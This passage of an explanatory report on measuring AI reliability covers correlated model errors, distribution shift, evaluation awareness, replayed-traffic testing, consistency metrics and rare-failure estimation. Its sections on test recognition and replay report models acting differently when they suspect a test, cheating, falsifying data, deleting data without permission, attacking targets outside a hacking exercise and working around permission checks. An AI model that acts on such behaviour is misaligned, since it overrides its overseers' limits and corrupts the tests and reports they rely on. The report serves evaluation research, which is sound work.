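The formula assumes that incoming errors are independent, an assumption that can fail here just as it can when multiplying the confidence of each step. Suppose the reader's summary is wrong 20% of the time, two agents copy it exactly, and a fourth agent accepts whatever they send. All four are then wrong together 20% of the time, but the formula treats the two copies as separate risks and gives the fourth agent an error rate of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. The acceptance rates are another weakness, because they come from the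 models' own reports of how far they accepted each message.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on groups of four agents, using open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on school mathematics, medical questions and programming. It raised AUROC by an average of 6.1% in relative terms, which would turn 0.65 into about 0.69. A second measure, which shows how much accuracy improves when the most uncertain outputs are discarded first, rose by 47.6%. This percentage is larger partly because some starting values were close to zero. In one case the measure rose from 0.005 to 0.102. In a few settings the method made the estimates worse.

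Agreement among agents can also be misleading. Suppose a reviewing agent approves 90% of correct account changes and 10% of wrong ones, and half of all proposed changes are correct. Each independent approval multiplies the odds that a change is correct by nine, so three give odds of 729 to 1, or a 99.9% probability. But if the second and third reviewers just follow the first, the odds are still 9 to 1, or a 90% probability.

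Lin and colleagues call this false consensus. They describe a method by Huang and others that tests whether each agent would have voted the same way without seeing the other agents' messages. The method gives less weight to votes that change. It can detect copying, but not errors the agents would have made on their own.

### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies often make related errors even when they don't communicate, so using them as reviewers may not make the reviews independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

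Some of this agreement is expected, because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others and a mistake in the answer key would make every good model "wrong" in the same way. But the overlap was larger between models from the same company, and more accurate models had more similar errors even when their developers and designs differed. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but provide a less independent check on one another.

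Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, whereas human forecasters usually show 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging would reduce it by 53%. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, so the two groups may not be strictly comparable.

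When safeguards that are supposed to be separate fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. At the bank, a second model may approve a wrong fee because it learned the same outdated rule as the first. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when one model graded another's answers. The grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This overstatement was often largest for models from the same company. The grading model also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes rejected their right answers.

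Shared errors can also affect people who deal with several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have excluded only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. But applying to more employers helps a misjudged applicant less than it would if the models' errors were independent, and the same could be true for a borrower who applies to several banks.

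## What happens when conditions differ from those of training and testing?

A bank can rely on calibration and error rates measured on past cases only while new cases resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. In an example from Rudner and Toner, a self-driving car trained in San Francisco encounters snow in Boston. Engineers who know about the move can prepare the car for snow, but most shifts happen without warning. With language models and agents, it can be hard even to identify what has shifted.

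### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a loan application and y its outcome. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift by which probabilities change:

- In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the chance of each outcome for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the bank starts advertising to riskier customers.
- In a label shift, the mix of outcomes, P(y), changes, but P(x | y) stays the same. In a recession, more borrowers default, but their applications look like those of past defaulters.
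- In a concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. After a rise in interest rates, an application that used to mean a 3% risk of default means a 6% risk.

The accurate credit model from the earlier example gives 80% of borrowers a 3% chance of default and the rest 28%, for an overall default rate of 8%. Each kind of shift could double that rate to 16%, but the effects on the forecasts would be very different.

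| Shift | Share of borrowers given 28% | Default rate of those given 3% | Default rate of those given 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3% | 28% |
| Covariate | 52% | 3% | 28% |
| Label | 24% | 6% | 46% |
| Concept | 20% | 6% | 56% |

The covariate shift doubles the bank's defaults, but the forecasts are still right. The model badly understates the risk after the label or concept shift. Real covariate shifts are often worse than this one, because the model may have been trained on few records of the kind of applicant who is now common, so its forecasts for them may never have been accurate.

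### Do uncertainty estimates rise when they should?

Ideally, a model would become less confident as its inputs became less familiar. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift, when data differ from the training data. It used classification tasks. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling fitted to familiar data did worse than other methods on shifted data. Deep ensembles performed best under shift, but they also got worse as it grew.

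Later work has not removed the problem. *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates don't reliably flag unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data, which resemble a bank's records more than photographs do. In a 2026 example, the ensemble of five networks was no more uncertain about house numbers than about familiar photographs. Engineers can train a model to be uncertain about examples from outside its usual data, but Rudner and Toner warn that a medical classifier trained this way on common image defects may still fail at a hospital with different equipment.

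A pure concept shift is even worse because the applications look the same as before, so no uncertainty estimate computed from the application alone can reflect it.

### Detecting a shift and correcting for it

Banks therefore watch the data as well as the model. A common drift statistic in lending is the population stability index, which compares the share of borrowers in each score band now with the share when the bank built the model:

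PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift. In the example, the index is 0.47 for the covariate shift, the only one of the three shifts that left the forecasts right. It is 0.01 for the label shift and zero for the concept shift, which doubled every borrower's risk. A bank can detect a concept shift only from outcomes, and it may wait a year to learn which loans default.

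If the bank knows what kind of shift it faces, it can correct for the shift by reweighting old cases. Under a covariate shift, each old case gets the weight P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x). The weight is 0.52 ÷ 0.20 = 2.6 for borrowers given a 28% risk of default and 0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 0.6 for the rest. If 1,000 past loans include 56 defaults in the first group and 24 in the second, the weighted number of defaults is 2.6 × 56 + 0.6 × 24 = 160, which gives the correct default rate of 16%. The method fails for applicants unlike any in the old data, because calculating their weight would require dividing by zero.

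Under a label shift, the bank can estimate the new default rate before any loan has defaulted. In the past, 70% of defaulters and about 16% of those who repaid had a score of 28%. If 24% of borrowers now have that score, the new default rate must be about 16%. This calculation depends on the shift being a label shift. If the bank applied it to the covariate shift, in which 52% of borrowers have a score of 28%, it would get a default rate of 67%. If it treated the label shift as a covariate shift, it would get 9%. The bank can't tell from the scores alone which kind of shift has occurred.

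When new cases are no longer exchangeable with old ones, conformal ranges need correcting too. The price ranges that covered 95% of ordinary homes and 70% of unusual ones met their 90% target only because one home in five was unusual. If half of new homes are unusual, coverage falls to 82.5%. Weighted conformal prediction sets the threshold by counting each unusual home in the calibration set 2.5 times and each ordinary one 0.625 times. This widens the ranges and restores the 90% average, provided the change is a covariate shift and the weights are correct. Rudner and Toner point out that it is often impossible to detect when the assumptions behind a conformal guarantee have failed.

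Adaptive conformal methods assume nothing about the shift, but they need to learn each outcome soon after the prediction. The bank adjusts its working error rate, α, after every sale:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.10 − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the last range missed the price and 0 if it didn't. With a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.1. The two balance when one range in ten misses. If α starts at 10%, the share of misses over T sales can differ from 10% by at most 0.91 ÷ (0.01T), whatever happens to prices. That is about nine percentage points after 1,000 sales and 0.9 after 10,000.

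This guarantee holds only on average over time, so the ranges can be too narrow throughout a crash and too wide for long afterwards. It also depends on learning the actual outcome soon after each prediction, which a bank can do for house prices but not for loans or letters.

### A shift from what?

All these corrections compare new conditions with old ones, but the old conditions are largely unknown for a language model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers only to "diverse datasets". A bank therefore can't compute P_old(x) for a customer's letter or tell whether the model was trained on many like it.

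Even with a full list of the training data, it wouldn't be obvious whether some inputs count as familiar. For example, a model may have read thousands of letters about frozen accounts but none written under this bank's rules. Customers also use a chatbot for unplanned purposes, such as getting help with a tax return. Differences are easiest to identify when something changes after a model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for both models, so a fee that the bank changed in July is a clear case of concept shift, because the same question now has a different answer.

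There is little evidence about how well uncertainty estimates for text work on unfamiliar tasks, except that the rankings of estimators change and probes do poorly on new kinds of question. A semantic entropy threshold that the bank chose using letters about fees may be wrong for letters about mortgages. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to adapt a model to new conditions, including supplying documents, training it further and editing its stored facts. One advantage of supplying the current fee list is that the bank can change it the same day.

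### One name, several models

The system itself can also change while the bank's letters stay the same. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, note that a supplier can change the model's weights and safety training on its own schedule. A bank's rules for managing models usually require a new validation when the bank changes something. A change by the supplier does not trigger that requirement, so the bank may rely on a validation of a model it no longer uses.

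The scores that OpenAI's system card gives for previously launched models may come from later versions of those models and so differ from the scores published at launch, which complicates comparisons. Scores published under one model's name can also include another model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its index on Claude Fable 5, Fable's safeguards passed roughly 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them. Artificial Analysis included these answers in a blended score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included such answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

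A model's behaviour can change noticeably while it is in service. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and its successor. Some of this variation probably comes from changes in customers' requests and some from OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions, but the data don't separate the two.

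Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest automatically querying the supplier for the model's current version and treating a change as a reason to revalidate. This works only if the supplier reports every change. A bank can also send the same few hundred letters to the model every week and have someone check the replies for errors. This would reveal a large change in the error rate even if the supplier had not reported a change to the model.

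### Shifts that an agent causes

An agent can move into unfamiliar conditions even if nothing outside it changes, because each step builds on the agent's earlier outputs, as Lin and colleagues note. If the bank's agent opens the wrong card's record at step 3, its remaining steps take place in a situation that a correct run never reaches and the bank's tests may barely have covered.

Steps are therefore not exchangeable. Step 40 depends on the 39 before it and can't be swapped with step 1, so a conformal threshold computed from individual steps has no guarantee. Whole runs may still be exchangeable. If they are, the bank can give each of 99 past tasks one score, such as the highest uncertainty at any step, and set a threshold that at most 10% of similar new tasks will exceed on average. This requires much more data, because 99 runs of 50 steps count as 99 cases rather than 4,950.

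Using the threshold can itself cause a shift. Suppose the agent now stops and asks the customer whenever a step exceeds the threshold. The guarantee still limits how many tasks the agent interrupts, but it doesn't cover the steps after the customer replies, because no calibration run contained such a reply.

Memory can make whole runs non-exchangeable too. If the agent saves notes after each task, the hundredth task depends on notes from the first 99. One false note, for instance that the bank waives every first late fee, could affect all later customers. If the agent waives fees freely, customers will hear about it and more will ask for waivers. An update to the account software or to another agent can also make later runs differ from earlier ones, and the team responsible for the first agent may not know about the update.

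Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring an agent's written reasoning as well as its results, since the results can look stable while the reasons behind them change. Their method converts the reasoning into vectors and measures how far these have moved from the vectors recorded at validation. In a simulation with 17 agents, they first set the alarm threshold in a common way, by comparing two halves of the validation runs. This wrongly flagged roughly 90% of the healthy agents in the highest risk class, because the samples differed in size from those in production. When they set the threshold using samples of the same size, the alarm flagged every drifting agent and no healthy ones. However, the drift was artificial, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determines its actions.

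### Models that recognise tests

A model may be able to tell a test from real use even when the test looks realistic to an engineer, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were from tests. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed-model families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model scored highest.

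Such figures depend on the method. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. The wording of the question also mattered, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately. They regard the result as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

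Williams and colleagues found a sharper separation when they had GPT-5.2 classify its own runs. It labelled runs as tests 99% to 100% of the time for six groups of standard tests, but only 5.4% of the time for real conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that the distinction is also present inside the network. In all six models studied, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

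Models also suggest, without being asked, that they may be being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before release and found such remarks in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 28% of samples at the high setting. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 also voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked at internal states instead. In 43% of audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%.

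### What recognition does to a test result

Recognition biases a test only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate t when it takes a task for a test and at rate u when it takes it for real, and it takes a share r of tasks for tests. The overall rate is

rt + (1 − r)u

If t and u are equal, r doesn't matter. But suppose the bank's agent skips a required confirmation in 0.1% of the tasks it believes are tests and 2% of those it believes are real. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will skip the confirmation in 0.12% of tests and 1.9% of real tasks, a rate about 16 times as high. Running more tests would only narrow the error bars around 0.12%. Reweighting the results wouldn't help much either, because the agent would mistake only about ten of every 1,000 tests for real tasks. That is too few to expect even one failure, and the bank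 couldn't tell which ten they were.

The evidence on how much t and u differ is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. A small experiment on a newer model suggests that this may be changing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The 34% may also be too low, since the model could have suspected a test without the added line.

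The bias can also go the other way, because a model may behave worse if it believes nothing real is at stake. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its actions. The institute said the results would be notably weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake.

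Some testers have therefore declined to draw conclusions. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo considers such low rates little evidence either way, because Astra often mentioned being tested and the testing period was short. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that another outside evaluator issued no alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. cheema objects that Anthropic published how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests, but no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed its behaviour. Readers need that estimate to correct the other results.

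### Testing on replayed traffic

One remedy is to test on real requests. Williams and colleagues developed a method that they call deployment simulation:

1. They take a random sample of real conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of each is the forecast for the new model.
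4. After release, they run the same checks on real conversations and compare the rates.

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The method also correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by at least half from one model to the next, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The method did better than that assumption mainly where rates changed a lot.

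The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which was forecast to happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but happened in 35.2. Differences between the replay software and the live system caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the change in users' requests between models would have left no error larger than a factor of about 2.5. Forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were still usable, with an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. For ordinary chat, a moderate shift in requests therefore seems to matter less than an inaccurate copy of the system. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold if a new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

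A bank could use the same method before it moves to a new version of its model, by replaying last month's letters and having staff check a sample of the replies. Agents are harder to replay, because a new agent may call a tool that the old one never used, and letting it act on real accounts would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original run, a copy of the files, past tool results and read-only network services. When a model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as chance. When the simulator lacked these aids, the simulated run was chosen only 11.6% of the time.

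Replay was less convincing with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found serious misbehaviour by Astra, such as deleting data without permission, in 0.063% of them, compared with 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the simulated runs were now taken for real ones only 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, but this check can't rule out that a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

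Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but it finds failures only after they happen. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 before release and found the model working around safety restrictions or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A bank could also start by monitoring its own employees' use of an agent, limited to reversible transactions. But employees know the bank's rules and write clearer requests than customers do, so opening the agent to the public would be another distribution shift.

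## What can test runs show about consistency and rare failures?

Even a realistic test can mislead a bank if the only result is a success rate. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. The first always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the other one, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task. If the bank picks a task at random and runs it eight times, the first agent has an 80% chance of succeeding every time, compared with 0.8⁸, or about 17%, for the second.

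The steady agent is usually easier to manage, because the bank can find out which tasks it fails and give them to employees. The erratic agent's failures aren't tied to particular tasks, but retrying helps if the bank can recognise a failure and the agent hasn't done anything irreversible. Three attempts would include at least one success 99% of the time.

### A score for consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, then

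consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1, and the erratic agent scores 0.6² = 0.36.

With few runs per task, the score comes out too high, because chance variation in p raises the average of the squares. The erratic agent, for example, would score about 0.49 on average with five runs per task. Scores based on different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable. The score also depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues want their metrics to be independent of it. An agent that succeeds or fails 95% of the time can't have a true score below 0.9² = 0.81, whereas any score from 0 to 1 is possible at 50% accuracy.

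### The Princeton reliability study

The Princeton researchers treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, which they drew from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs match in outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, and cost | Outcomes varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
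| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the request has different wording | Near the maximum for tool failures and formats, but very uneven for wording |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence | Calibration improved; AUROC improved on only one of the two benchmarks |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and severity of the violations | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

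The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. In further runs, the team made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats or paraphrased the instructions.

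Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide the rare disasters of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

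Consistency and the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures lagged furthest behind. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Scoring may also explain part of this, since a weak model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate reliability metrics are needed because current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks. They accept that a model that always succeeded would also be consistent, making these metrics unnecessary. They also acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and an agent that can solve a problem in several ways may cope better with obstacles. For a bank, consistent refund decisions matter more than a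 consistent order of steps.

The study reports twelve metrics but covers only two benchmarks, one of them with only 26 tasks, and uses a single agent program for each benchmark. A language model judged the safety violations. Running the agents at temperature zero may also have made them look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

### Getting every answer right

Consistency is also hard to achieve on much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with four variants of the same task. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which takes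 16 correct answers in a row.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences in accuracy between models also became large on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

If errors were spread randomly over questions and attempts, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. On single questions, GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the steady agent. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try and had a 97.5% chance of being right four times in a row on the same question, so nearly all its errors were on questions it failed every time.

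The stricter measure therefore reflects consistent errors as well as randomness. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. Run-to-run variation seems to be falling quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got 9.2% of questions right on some but not all of four tries, compared with 3.8% for Fable 5.2. The Princeton study included neither model, so its finding of slow progress may be out of date for single answers. It is unknown whether consistency on long agent tasks has improved as much.

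Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these results don't give an error rate for everyday use. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one try, but nobody measured how often they would get all 16 answers right. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, which matters more to a bank that processes scanned documents than to one that answers typed letters.

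### Random and systematic errors

A bank needs to know whether a model's errors are random or systematic, because they call for different remedies. Suppose the correct fee is $10. A model whose answers average $12, with a standard deviation of $1, has a systematic error, or bias, of $2. Its mean squared error is

bias² + variance = 4 + 1 = 5

so 20% of the error is random. If the answers average $10.50 with a standard deviation of $2, the random share is 4 ÷ 4.25, or 94%.

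In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call this share "error-incoherence". They asked whether capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question.

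The random share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions tend to need more reasoning. The researchers therefore also compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts had a markedly higher random share, although their accuracy was similar. In larger Qwen3 models, the random share was lower on easy questions but level or higher on the hardest ones, though the results for the hardest questions were noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

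Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that the measure can be misleading. On a multiple-choice question, a model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum error-incoherence of 1. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. If g is the share of samples with the right answer and m the share with the model's most common answer, the measure is approximately

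(1 − m) ÷ (1 − g)

When the most common answer is right, m equals g and the result is 1, no matter how rare the errors are. The measure can therefore rise just because a model has become more accurate. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data for three model families with four other measures, including how often two samples disagree. By all four measures, the largest model in each family varied less than the smallest.

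This is a strong objection to using error-incoherence to measure how erratic a model is overall. It's a weaker objection to the definition, because the errors of a model that is usually right are mostly random. It also doesn't easily explain the comparison of long and short attempts, where accuracy hardly differed.

Graham and colleagues add that varied answers don't always indicate confusion, because a question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both problems, sampled 20 answers to each and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. Answers from the 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. A bank should likewise check whether its fee policy allows only one decision before it treats different decisions as errors.

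Averaging repeated answers reduces random errors but not systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A bank can't average payments or other actions in this way.

### Error bars on a test score

A success rate from a test is only an estimate, and the formula for the loaded die gives its margin of error. For an agent that succeeds on 80 of 100 independent tasks, the standard error is

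√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

or four percentage points. The 95% range is about two standard errors either side, from 72% to 88%. Halving it would take 400 tasks.

Running the same tasks again may not make the estimate more precise. Five runs of each of the 100 tasks produce 500 results, but the steady agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so its standard error remains four points. The erratic agent's results are independent, so its standard error falls to 1.8 points. Most agents would fall somewhere in between, so adding new tasks usually reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones.

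Similar tasks also provide less information than unrelated ones, because an agent that fails one is more likely to fail the others. When tasks come in groups of m, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 in their groups of four questions. At 0.20, the multiplier is 1.6, so the standard error on 100 tasks rises from 4 to 5.1 points. The test is then only as informative as one with about 63 unrelated tasks.

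Kelly and colleagues allow for this with a clustered bootstrap. They repeatedly draw 136 families at random from the original 136, allowing duplicates, and recalculate the score each time. The spread of these scores gives the margin of error. Because they draw whole families, related questions stay together. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, plus or minus 6.4 points.

Both methods give a misleading margin of error of zero when a test finds no failures. Many models solved at least one question in each of the 136 families, so the researchers used a different formula for this measure, the Wilson interval, which gives these models a range of 97.3% to 100%.

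### What a test with no failures proves

There is also a simple rule for this situation. If an agent fails at a true rate p and its runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that would produce such a test only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred failure-free runs show only that the rate is probably below 3%. The bank needs about 300,000 failure-free runs to show that it is below one in 100,000. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the bank needs roughly 470,000 runs in total to show the same.

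Even such low rates can matter. For example, a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output each time, will produce one harmful output a day on average (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

The 300,000 runs must also meet conditions that are hard to satisfy. If the bank runs 100 tasks 3,000 times each, it learns a lot about those tasks but has still sampled only 100, and as many as 3% of other tasks could fail every time. The tests must also have the same mix of tasks as real use, and the agent must behave the same way in both, which is doubtful if it can tell when it is being tested.

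The 3/n bound holds only if every failure is detected. If the checker misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Employees would need 10,000 hours to check 300,000 letters at two minutes each, so the bank would probably use another model to check them and accept some missed errors.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a new model, prompt or tool may invalidate the evidence from earlier tests. They also warn against treating a count of incidents as a rate. Ten complaints about wrong fees represent a much higher complaint rate if the agent handled 1,000 requests than if it handled a million.

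### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers are trying to avoid these enormous tests by getting more information from each query. A test normally records only whether a reply was acceptable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates the probability that each query will produce a bad reply, even if it hasn't done so in testing. It then extrapolates from how this probability rises among the riskiest queries.

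For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a bad reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this pattern for many distributions. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

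A test on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would produce a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The errors nevertheless averaged a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

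The forecasts assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries and that ten queries are enough to reveal the trend. Neither assumption is safe if users change their requests until one works. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, so using 1,000 queries to predict the worst of a billion would go well beyond their evidence.

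Angell and colleagues instead examine how likely a model is to give a bad reply to one particular query. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, sample from the altered model and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful reply counts as

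probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

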